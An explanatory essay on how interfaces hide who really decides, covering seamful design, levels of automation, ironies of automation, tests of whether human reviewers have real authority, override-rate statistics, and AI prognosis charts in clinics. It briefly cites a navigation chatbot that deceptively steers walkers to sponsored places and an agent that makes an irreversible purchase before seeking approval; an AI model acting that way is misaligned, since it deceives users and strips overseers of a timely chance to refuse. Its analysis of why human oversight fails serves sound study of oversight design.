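# When an AI interface hides who is in control

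## What an interface can hide, and from whom

An interface is the part of a system that a person deals with directly, such as a lever, a screen, a form or a voice on the telephone. Most of the system stays out of sight. Designers call an interface *invisible* when people can get a result without attending to the system that produces it. Since the early 1990s, many designers have considered this a mark of good work, often rightly. But the techniques that save people effort can also hide who makes the decisions, and people who don't know who decides can't tell whom to ask, or what to press, to get a different outcome.

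An automatic gearbox hides a great deal without doing harm. Few drivers could explain why it selects fourth gear over third, and most never notice the change, but they still decide where the car goes and how fast. Now imagine an insurance office where software accepts or refuses claims and sends out the letters at midnight. A clerk's screen lists each claim, the amount and the rule that the software applied, above a button that reads "Approve". The same letter goes out whether or not she presses it, so she controls nothing, even though her screen shows far more than a gear lever does.

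So a designer can hide how a system works while making clear who decides, or do the reverse. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), a paper on walking directions from chatbots, gives the example of a navigation assistant that steers pedestrians to sponsored places while praising their atmosphere. The paper proposes disclosing the sponsorship. A walker who reads "sponsored" learns that an advertiser influenced the route, and can act on that without knowing how the routing software works.

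An interface can also hide whose labour produces the result, even without a computer. In the dining room at Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's house in Virginia, food and wine arrived by dumbwaiter and by a revolving door with shelves, so guests saw little of the enslaved people who had prepared and carried the food.

When software and people share the work, an interface can hide the role of either. A person may sign the letter or take the call when software has already decided the matter. Or a company may sell a service as automatic when workers the customer never sees do part of it by hand.

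The two arrangements mislead different people. In the insurance office, the claimant is misled because the letter mentions a human reviewer, and so is an auditor who receives only a log of button presses. The clerk may know that her button does nothing, or she may not have found out because she has always pressed it. When people do work that appears to be done by a machine, the workers know this, but the customer doesn't, and perhaps neither does the investor or the regulator.

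### Computers that vanish

In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser argued for computers that disappear from users' awareness. Weiser, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had coined the term *ubiquitous computing* in 1988 for a world in which many small computers, built into everyday objects, would replace the personal computer. He and his colleagues were building prototypes in three sizes, from inch-wide badges to wall displays, and expected a room to hold hundreds of such devices. He thought people would use them as they use writing, the way they read a street sign without noticing that they are reading.

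Weiser's other example was the car. The shop manual of a typical automobile listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, which started the engine, cleaned the windscreen and locked the doors. He wrote that a driver who paid close attention might notice each motor come on, but that there would be no point in doing so. He later called the coming period "the age of calm technology", when technology would recede into the background of people's lives. The blog post *Ubiquitous Computing/ Mark Weiser* (2006) reproduces the passage.

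Street signs and motors don't disappear in quite the same way, though. A reader stops noticing the letters on a sign because she has learned to read, and she can look at them again whenever she likes, but the motors are out of sight because an engineer put them behind a panel. Thomas Wendt makes a similar point in *Designing for Transparency and the Myth of the Modern Interface*, where he asks designers to aim for "transparent" interfaces rather than invisible ones. His model is the glass of a telephone screen, which people look and act through while knowing it is there. In his account, visibility comes in degrees, and people cannot learn from, work around or repurpose an interface they cannot perceive at all.

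Weiser himself warned that hundreds of networked computers in every room, all able to sense the people near them, could make past totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy". He named corporate superiors, overzealous officials and marketing firms as likely abusers of the data, and proposed building in encryption from the start. Encryption protects against eavesdroppers, but much less against an employer who runs the badge system and holds the keys. The essay's portrait of daily life has the same gap. Sal wakes to an alarm clock that asks "Coffee?" and waits for her to say yes. Through her window she then sees electronic trails of her neighbours' comings and goings, and no neighbour in the scene has switched the tracking off. It is clear that Sal decides whether to have coffee, but much less clear who decided about the trails.

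By 2013, invisibility had become a slogan among interface designers. The essay *No to NoUI* (2013) objected that it fed a myth that technology is immaterial, and gave the example of "the cloud", a soft term for undersea cables and power-hungry infrastructure. Its author was a designer who had himself spent years trying to get interaction off the screen.

### Beautiful seams

A *seam* is a point where parts of a system meet or fail to fit. *Seamless* design hides seams from users, and *seamful* design shows chosen ones so that people can act on them. *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, by the computer scientists Chalmers and MacColl, says that Weiser asked for invisible tools and others turned this into a demand for seamless ones. It cites IBM, a European research programme and a leading journal of the field, which all asked for "seamless" systems in pursuit of his vision.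 Yet in talks in 1994 and 1995, Weiser had called seamlessness a misleading goal and argued for systems with "beautiful seams". He said, in substance, that it is easy to make everything the same but hard to let each thing be itself alongside other things. He used to complain about the seamless integration of a paint program with a text editor, which in practice forced people to use only one. He wanted to brush over some letters, search and replace the brushed letters as text, and then paint on the result.

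A mobile phone shows some seams and hides others. Its signal bars show the strength of the connection, so a caller who sees one bar can walk to the window. The phone hides the handover from one transmitter to the next, and hardly anyone misses seeing it. Some phones could display the current transmitter cell, and either Chalmers or MacColl chose to switch that display on. They treat seamful and seamless design as ends of a continuum and do not claim that seamlessness is always bad.

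Their own museum system shows how hiding the wrong seam can make extra work for users. One visitor walked through an exhibition in Glasgow with a handheld computer while two others toured it remotely, one in virtual reality and one on the web, and all three could see each other on a map. Ultrasonic sensors located the walking visitor to within about half a metre half of the time, and to within 1.83 metres in 95 per cent of readings, but the map showed the position as a sharp point. The point sometimes jumped by as much as two metres, and the visitors had to work out where their companion was by talking. The authors concluded that a blurred patch might have been more useful. They list four policies for a designer who has uncertain data: show only what is known to be correct, show everything as though it were correct, show the uncertainty, or exploit it. The map followed the second policy.

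Inman and Ribes later revisited this debate and declined to take a side. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument: no system reveals everything, so seamful and seamless design are compatible, and designers must choose which boundaries to reveal and which to hide. That seems right, and it means designers can't justify hiding a particular seam just by pointing out that all interfaces hide things. They have to explain why they hid it and from whom, since an engineer may be able to see a seam that a customer can't. *PatchLens* also cites a rule of thumb from Chalmers and Galani that designers should reveal a seam when the user's task is to understand or change the mechanism beneath it. Later work applies seamful design to AI because reviewers who correct a system's decisions have such a task, unlike phone users whose calls are passing from one cell to another.

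### Levels of automation

Engineers have mostly used a scale to describe who decides. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed *levels of automation* in 1978 to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or it wasn't. The familiar version has ten levels. At level one the person does everything. At level two the computer lists options, at three it narrows them, and at four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at six the person has a limited time to veto it. From level seven the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. At seven the computer always reports what it did, at eight it reports if somebody asks, and at nine it reports only if its own program calls for it. At ten it acts without reference to the person.

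The top levels of the scale differ mainly in how much the system conceals. The imaginary insurance clerk sees a level-five screen, but the process behind it runs at level seven or above.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. This affects who decides, because a person can formally keep the choice of action while software does all the gathering and analysis. If the software drops an inconvenient document at the first stage, the person at the third chooses freely, but among options that the omission has already shaped.

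Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* grants this, but adds that the levels in the 1978 paper were never meant to provide any. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. A more basic complaint is that the levels form a single line from manual to automatic, which implies that more automation always means less control for the person. The gearbox is a small counterexample. The levels also describe how a process is designed rather than how people use it, so a process that needs human approval is at level five whether the human reads the case or clicks without looking.

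### Why the person at the controls may be unable to step in

People tend to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, which is called *automation bias*. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, reports that accident analysts found two forms of this bias after airlines introduced the autopilot. Some pilots followed the autopilot blindly, and others failed to act because it had given them no advice or alert. People also agree with a system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own, according to findings cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

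Deferring to a machine can still be sensible. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* acknowledges that machines do better than people at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. Someone who goes along with a good system will usually be right. People also defer to other people. The same article cites the 1977 Tenerife collision, the deadliest accident in aviation, in which junior crew were reluctant to challenge their captain.

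More careful operators are not the cure for bias, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Writing about chemical plants and flight decks, she began with the designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him, but still leaves him the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder to do well.

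Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become a novice again. He also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. Someone who must step in during an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs to be more skilled than average because something unusual has gone wrong.

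People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Laboratory studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Forcing operators to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the computer works faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, he cannot check it in real time. He can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

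She observes that an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it, so that the readings stay normal until the trend is beyond control. The gearbox argument therefore has a limit, because hiding how a system works leaves control with the person only as long as they can use it without that knowledge. The driver of an automatic never has to take over the choice of gears at speed, but a plant operator does have to take over from the controller, as the pilot of China Airlines Flight 006 had to take over from the autopilot in 1985. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes how reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure helped to disorient him, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet.

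Bainbridge's short paper draws on other people's findings and her knowledge of industrial plants, not on an experiment of its own. She allowed for exceptions, such as when shutting down is so simple and cheap that a machine can do it and nobody needs to take over. Her remedies included some hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators and automatic systems that fail obviously. Later evidence that drivers using adaptive cruise control respond more slowly to hazards is consistent with her argument. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. They write as advocates, and call the evidence that her irony applies to agents "emerging". Their more general point, that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, needs less proof.

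Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their own skills. The operators had a working control but could use it only when no manager was watching, and tests of real authority have to account for cases like this.

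## How researchers test whether a person has real authority

A test of authority has to detect when a person has a working control but no permission to use it, as the night-shift operators at Bainbridge's plant did, and when a person has permission to use a control that does nothing, like the insurance clerk's button. It is easier to start by checking whether the control works, since anyone who can inspect the system can find out what using it does.

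### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify a person's role by what happens when she does nothing. She is a *gate* if the process then produces no output, and a *switch* if it runs to the end by itself but she could have stopped it or changed the result. They offer these terms as more exact versions of "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which writers on AI use loosely. For example, a "human in the loop" may be someone who labels training data, or a manager who could in theory overrule hiring software.

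The letter goes out whatever the clerk does, so she is neither a gate nor a switch. Her employer could make her a gate by holding each letter until she presses "Approve", or a switch by adding a "Hold" button that works until midnight. The screen could look nearly the same in all three cases. The difference would show when she was off sick, because no letters would go out if she were a gate and all of them would if she were a switch.

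On the ten-level automation scale, the dividing line falls between level five, where the machine needs a person's approval to act, and level six, where it acts unless the person vetoes it. On the scale, this is one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux call it a change in kind. The example of the sick clerk suggests that they are right, because when the clerk doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six.

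A gate doesn't necessarily have more authority than a switch. Someone who clicks "Approve" on every case without thinking is still a gate, because the process stops without her click, but she oversees nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the word *overseer* for a person who has systematic preparation for the task and can watch the process and step in to reduce its risks substantially. On their definitions an overseer is a kind of switch, and a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a gate who isn't paying attention.

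This is partly a matter of wording. A clerk who reads each file and refuses the bad ones is overseeing in any ordinary sense, and Baum and Laux would say she holds two roles at once. They consider this risky because someone whose job is to keep a process moving has less critical distance from it.

A person's role also depends on where we draw the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route through traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than a person could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. She plays no part in emergency braking, though she may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. The claim that the driver is in control can therefore be true of some of the car's functions and false of others.

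### What an answer can change

A person may be able to hold up a process without having any say in its result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) captures this by sorting set-ups according to how a program may consult the person. Its model comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An *oracle machine* is a program that can pause to ask a question and resume with the answer. Mathematicians use it to study what a program could compute with help. Chiodo and colleagues replace the oracle with a fallible human.

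Asking a person a question doesn't always give her influence. The program might ignore the reply, or reach the same result by another path. Researchers define a *real query* as a point where the computation forks and the branches don't all have the same set of possible outputs. The person may also write an emergency stop, but a halt doesn't count as an output.

They illustrate the resulting set-ups with a route planner. In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real query and just shows the driver one route to accept or reject. In *endpoint action*, it makes exactly one query, at the end, when it shows several routes and the driver picks one. In *involved interaction*, it makes more than one query, possibly without limit, as the driver and planner go back and forth over when to leave, where to stop and what kind of road to take.

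Let x be the case, f the person's way of answering questions, and g(x) the overall result. In trivial monitoring, g(x) is the same whatever f is, unless the person halts the program. In endpoint action, the program turns the case into one question, q(x), and returns the person's answer as its result, so g(x) = f(q(x)). Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction. In involved interaction, each question may depend on earlier answers, so a single question q(x) is generally not enough, and this is a Turing reduction.

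The two classifications can place the same person differently. If a clerk's approval releases a letter and her refusal leaves it in the tray, Baum and Laux would class her as a gate, but Chiodo and colleagues would class her as a trivial monitor. If she also had a button that sent a different letter, Chiodo and colleagues would say she answers a real query. So it is worth asking both whether the process needs her and whether she can shape the result. "Trivial" is used here in its mathematical sense, and it sounds too dismissive when the output is dangerous. For someone overseeing a weapon, the power to stop it may be the only power that matters, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping is a crucial safety role.

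The researchers still prefer involved interaction. A person learns something about what the program is doing from each real query, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But they concede that a long series of questions can look like engagement while hardly changing the output, and that a longer chain makes it harder to identify whose decision caused a failure. The formal classes also don't account for how much people can handle. In principle, a planner that asks 20 yes-or-no questions could instead show one list of all 2²⁰ combinations of answers, but no driver could choose from more than a million entries.

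Outsiders will find the test hard to apply. If changing one answer changes the result, the query is real. But getting the same result each time after changing ten answers doesn't show that there is no real query, because the eleventh case might differ. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a machine could even invert the answers it receives, and nobody could rule that out without studying the program.

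### Whether there is still time

A working control is useless if someone is asked to use it too late. Baum and Laux discuss reviews that happen some time after the machine has decided. They focus on whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however many hours have passed. For example, a reviewer at the insurance office can stop any of the day's letters if the office holds them for her evening review, but if it posts them at once and she reviews the log on Friday, she can only affect next week's letters.

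One simple test is whether a request for approval arrives before an irreversible act. If it arrives afterwards, it is only a notice, however the button is labelled. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, observe that approval prompts can appear after the meaningful decision has been made. For example, an agent might buy a traveller a non-refundable flight to the wrong city, then ask her to approve the hotel. She can still refuse the hotel, but she has lost the chance to refuse the flight.

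Most acts are only partly reversible. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can still pay it a month late, but it can't undo the eviction of a claimant who needed the money for rent. Researchers therefore have to specify which effects a late "no" would still undo.

The person also needs enough time to understand the situation and act. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the sequence from the US accident investigators' report. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as another vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human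 reaction time. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

By the timing test, that warning was only a notice, because it came too late for the driver to act on it. An earlier warning might not have helped much. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites studies in which drivers needed about ten seconds to regain basic control from an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Even a warning at the moment of first detection would have given the driver less than ten seconds.

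Those takeover times apply to people who have stopped driving. Someone watching the road could have braked without any warning from the car. The Uber driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes in which the car had required no action. The job was to keep hands just off the wheel and a foot just off the pedal, because touching either would switch off the self-driving mode. Bainbridge's objection to monitoring work is fairly strong here. Criminal and civil liability nevertheless fell on the employee.

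When events move too fast for anyone to intervene, people can still set limits in advance, as the driver in Baum and Laux's example does with the emergency brakes. Baum and Laux count this as a form of correction if somebody keeps checking how the limits work and can revise them. Setting limits gives a person power over the range of actions a system may take, but not over the particular act in progress.

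### What the person has to know, want and be able to do

A person needs more than a working button and time to press it to be an effective overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they propose four conditions, all of which an effective overseer must meet.

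*Causal power* means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, but with software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", which only seem to have an effect. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. The clerk's "Approve" is a pseudo-option, and so is a veto that a supervisor always reverses, even if the software obeys it.

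*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and which action would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. A person may lack it because they are exhausted, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. For example, a racist who oversees an admissions system could have power, knowledge and self-control but use them to mark down applicants of colour.

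Sterz and colleagues argue that the conditions other than intention are what make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If that is right, blame and authority should go together, and an organisation that blames someone who lacked the power or the knowledge has misjudged who is responsible as well as created a bad safety arrangement. Critics could fairly object that terms like "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions must mostly be interpreted case by case. The terms are deliberately vague because a warehouse robot and a parole decision call for different amounts of each, but two assessors could disagree about whether the same office meets the conditions.

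The night-shift operators are hard to fit into this scheme, since they had the power, the knowledge and the will, and held back only when a manager was present. Sterz and colleagues treat such pressures as influences on the four conditions. They suggest, for instance, that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. They may be right about how these pressures work, but an assessment of the individual can easily miss them, so it makes sense to ask separately what happens to people who say no.

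Another difficulty arises when an overseer's knowledge comes from the system she oversees. Baum and Laux ask whether she could, in principle, have reached the same judgment without the system. A judge who sees a computer's estimate of reoffending risk can also read the file and hear the defendant, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality display could not form the same judgment without it. Their hardest case is an intensive-care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that it has shaped how she judges which patients are in danger. Even when she overrides an alarm, she relies partly on what she has learned from the system.

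This kind of dependence needn't harm the work, and the surgeon presumably operates better with the display. But it makes her less able to check the display, because she is likely to miss what it leaves out. Independence is also easier to lose than the courtroom example suggests. Sterz and colleagues point out that a high risk score draws the judge's attention to facts that agree with it. A possible remedy is to show her the score only after she has formed her own view. Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence that making people spend time thinking about a case before they decide partly counters this effect, though people like the system less.

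### Wagner's signs of a rubber stamp

Wagner approaches the matter from the employer's side. He coined *quasi-automation* for a process that is automatic in all but name because the person in it can only confirm the result. He proposes seven signs for recognising one:

- Time: the person has very little of it for each decision.
- Qualification: the person lacks the training that the task requires.
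- Liability: the person will take the blame if the system fails.
- Support: the work is disturbing or exhausting, and the employer offers little help with it.
- Adaptation: the person has to fit in with the system more than the system fits in with the person.
- Information: the person can't see everything relevant to the decision.
- Agency: the person lacks the authority to change the decision, or very rarely does so.

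Several of these signs overlap with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Liability is different, since blame alone doesn't reduce anyone's power. Wagner treats it as a clue to motive, because the more blame an operator carries, the more likely the organisation put a person there to carry it. But surgeons and airline captains carry a great deal of liability along with real authority, so the sign is informative only where liability is high and the other signs already point to a rubber stamp.

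Wagner applies his idea to border police and Facebook's content moderators as well as to self-driving cars. European border guards had on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller was legitimate. Police can in theory ignore the output of passenger-screening software. Wagner thinks that in practice they follow every lead, because each search also tests whether the software selects the right people, and skipping one would spoil the test. He bases this partly on conversations with people familiar with the practice, so the evidence is weaker than that from the driving studies. Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each item, and they had no say over the complaints that an algorithm had already filtered out.

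Wagner gives no thresholds or weights for these signs. A hospital pharmacist may be highly qualified but short of time, and the list doesn't establish whether that counts as quasi-automation. The signs are more useful for identifying arrangements to examine further than for judging them.

### Meaningful human control

All these criteria start from a person at a particular point in a process, whereas *meaningful human control* starts from the behaviour of the whole system. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis, drawing on a theory that people are responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons for and against acting.

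This yields two requirements for machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes *tracking* as the system's behaviour responding to the human's reasons. *Tracing* means that responsibility for what the system does leads back to human beings. An automatic gearbox meets the tracking requirement well enough because it changes gear in response to what the driver is trying to do, even though she never approves a change. So people can have meaningful control without approving or triggering each action.

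Testing for tracking also reveals a problem that testing only the user's controls would miss. If a navigation assistant steers a tourist past sponsored cafés, she makes every turn herself and can refuse any of them, but the route responds to the advertiser's reasons as well as hers.

The weak point is the phrase "the human", which could refer to different people. The insurance software may respond perfectly to the insurer's reasons, and responsibility for it may trace directly to the insurer's directors. Meaningful human control then exists, but the clerk and the claimant have none of it, so anyone who applies the idea has to specify whose control they mean. Tracing can also go wrong by leading to a person who was present but could do little. Chiodo and colleagues call such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and see the Uber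 employee as a scapegoat of this kind.

Liu and Xu report wide agreement on the ideal but little agreement on how to put it into practice. The ideal has no universally accepted definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. The narrower criteria are easier to apply to individual cases.

### Being informed and being able to act

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that the metaphor of a "human in the loop" itself does harm. They coined their title by analogy with *greenwashing*, which means making a product look kinder to the environment than it is. Humanwashing means using phrases like this to make a decision system look safe when the person in it has no evident effect.

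Researchers trace the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In everyday speech, a person kept in the loop receives news and isn't expected to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions to motors or valves, so a person inside the loop acts on the machine. A company can say that a clerk who receives a copy of every refusal letter is "in the loop" and be correct in the everyday sense, while customers and regulators understand the phrase in the engineering sense. Companies also have a legal motive to describe the clerk this way, since some European data-protection rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

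Wilson and colleagues go further and say that deployed decision systems contain no control loop, because their results don't routinely flow back to the sources of the information. This may be true of the diagrams, but it doesn't settle who has power, since a reviewer with a working veto can block a decision even if the diagram shows no loop. More usefully, when someone claims that a human is in control, they want readers to ask what effect the human has and whether any work provides evidence of it.

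A review of more than a hundred studies found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI was better than the person, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Otherwise, the pair did better than either alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a doctor using an AI could do better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the AI. But the results undermine the assumption that merely adding a human reviewer makes an accurate system safer.

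### What an override rate can and cannot show

The obvious way to test whether a reviewer has any effect is to measure how often she changes a result. Wagner uses this measure in his seventh sign. If the operator only very rarely disagrees with the machine, he considers it "highly likely" that she has too little agency. That inference can be wrong, as a worked example shows.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 100. An inattentive reviewer who overrides 100 outputs at random can expect to catch about one error, while the other 99 or so overrides fall on correct outputs. Both reviewers have an override rate of 1 per cent, so researchers couldn't tell from a log of button presses which one was better.

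To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers have to calculate the override rate separately for wrong and right outputs, then subtract the second rate from the first. The perfect reviewer overrides all 100 wrong outputs and none of the 9,900 right ones, so her rates are 1 and 0, and the difference is 1. The inattentive reviewer overrides about 1 of the 100 and 99 of the 9,900, so both of his rates are 0.01, and the difference is 0. Someone who overrode everything would also score 0. The difference shows whether a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Statisticians who evaluate medical tests call it Youden's index.

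Without any review, 100 outputs would be wrong. The table also includes an eager reviewer, who catches 90 of these errors but overrides 5 per cent of the right outputs. The last column is based on the assumption that overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Difference between the rates | Wrong after review |
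|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Inattentive | about 1 of 100 | about 99 of 9,900 | 1% | 0 | about 198 |
| Eager | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 5.85% | 0.85 | 505 |

The eager reviewer scores well and disagrees often, yet leaves five times as many wrong outputs as there were before. When a system is right 99 times in 100, even a small rate of mistaken overrides adds more errors than the reviewer removes. This is one way a person could make an accurate system worse, as in the review that Wilson and colleagues cite. The difference between the rates shows that a reviewer is attending to the right things, but whether the review is worth having also depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error kills someone and a mistaken override wastes ten minutes, the eager reviewer may be well worth having.

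Wagner's sign would wrongly flag a perfect reviewer who agrees with the machine 99 times in 100. A careless reviewer could also avoid suspicion by overriding more cases at random. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may deliberately do something similar, changing outputs to feel "needed".

A low override rate means little unless somebody knows roughly how often the system is wrong. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong and the reviewer overrode 100, she could have caught at most 5 per cent of the errors, even if every override was correct. The higher the error rate, the more damning a low override rate is. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same point in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. When reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, they write, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial, which they call *fictional human oversight*.

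To measure the difference, researchers need outputs whose correctness they know and the reviewer doesn't. Rechecking a sample of ordinary work is slow when errors are rare. In the example, a sample of 500 outputs would contain about five wrong ones, too few to judge a reviewer by. Researchers can instead plant errors. Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection rate for planted errors among the indicators that an organisation should track. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, reviewers who know about them may be more alert than usual, and somebody has to remove any that slip through before they do harm. In some fields, such as parole, people also disagree about what counts as an error.

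Researchers also need to count what finally happens, not only what the reviewer clicked. The insurance clerk could get a perfect score by spotting every planted error and pressing the right button each time, even if the same letters still went out at midnight. Researchers also can't tell from the score why a reviewer let an error pass. She may have missed it, or noticed it and worried about her manager's reaction.

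### A checklist for the cases

These criteria can be put as six questions about any person whom an organisation presents as being in charge:

1. What happens if the person does nothing: does the process stop, or carry on?
2. If the person says no, does the result change, does the process merely halt, or does everything go ahead as before?
3. Does the request come while the person can still prevent or undo the effects that matter, with enough time to understand them?
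4. What can the person see, and could they reach a judgment without relying on the system?
5. Does anyone routinely overrule or penalise people who disagree with the system?
6. How often does the person change wrong results, and how often right ones?

Researchers can answer the first two questions by inspecting the system or experimenting on it, because those questions depend on definitions and require no theory about people. Researchers have also taken measurements that help answer the question about time, at least for drivers, and part of the question about independent judgment. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which seeing a risk score changed people's decisions, sometimes making them less accurate or less fair.

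The remaining support is mostly argument. Sterz and colleagues derive their four conditions from psychology and theories of responsibility, and Wagner bases his seven signs on three cases. Chiodo and colleagues list five places where human review can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. They drew the list from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022 and later compared it with the literature. None of these works tests whether reviewers who meet its criteria catch more errors than reviewers who don't. Raw override rates are easier to find, such as those for reviewers of insurance and welfare decisions, but they are rarely reported with the error rate needed to interpret them.

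## Background AI in clinics

Medicine is perhaps the best case for keeping software in the background, because doctors already have the authority to decide and are short of time and attention. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31 per cent said they spent more than six hours a week writing up records after hours. Software could do much of this work for them. It could also take over some of their decisions, depending on what they still see and judge for themselves.

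### A prognosis in the corner of a slide

For decades, researchers have built *decision-support tools*, programs that suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or predict how a patient will fare. Many did well in the laboratory, but almost all failed in hospitals because clinicians rarely used them. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, blame designers' assumption that doctors would notice when they needed help, go to a program separate from the patient's record, and trust its advice.

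Yang and colleagues worked on the decision to implant a ventricular assist device, a pump that does part of a failing heart's work. For many patients who can't have a transplant, the pump is the only chance of a longer life, but many die soon after the operation, so a prediction of who will survive ought to be valuable. An earlier field study at three implant centres had shown why doctors were unlikely to look one up. They saw most cases as textbook, and they made decisions on ward rounds and in hallways, almost never in front of a computer. Nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators used the computers, but senior doctors made the decisions and trusted their colleagues far more than software.

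The researchers therefore put the prediction where doctors would see it anyway, in the slides for the meeting where the whole team discusses possible implants. In their design, a program would fill in the slide with the patient's data from the electronic record, which staff otherwise did by hand. A small line chart in the top right corner showed the patient's predicted chance of survival, along with the most likely causes of death. Doctors could ignore the chart if it matched their judgment. If it didn't, everyone would see the conflict, and the researchers hoped that the senior doctor would feel obliged to explain his reasoning. A nurse who disagreed with a surgeon could also point to the chart instead of claiming to know better.

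The researchers took the design to three American hospitals, interviewed nine senior doctors and eight other clinicians, and presented it at two of the hospitals' meetings. Nobody they interviewed objected to seeing a prediction at such meetings. One doctor said that a model draws on thousands of cases, whereas he was looking at a hundred and giving too much weight to the last three. Nurse practitioners and coordinators hoped the slides would help them be heard. They said that cardiologists had an incentive to implant more pumps, in sicker patients. They often found it hard to argue for letting a patient die, and some had gradually withdrawn from the decisions.

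The researchers couldn't establish whether the chart would slow a meeting down when needed. The hospitals wouldn't let them show predictions for current patients, in case these influenced a life-or-death decision, so they used invented ones. A long, awkward silence followed each presentation. The clinicians said they couldn't judge a patient they had never seen, and they questioned the model instead. Some concluded from the chart that a pump would be futile, while others concluded from the same chart that the patient needed one immediately. At one hospital, most people sat too far from the screen to read it and relied on printouts, so a subtle chart could easily have gone unnoticed.

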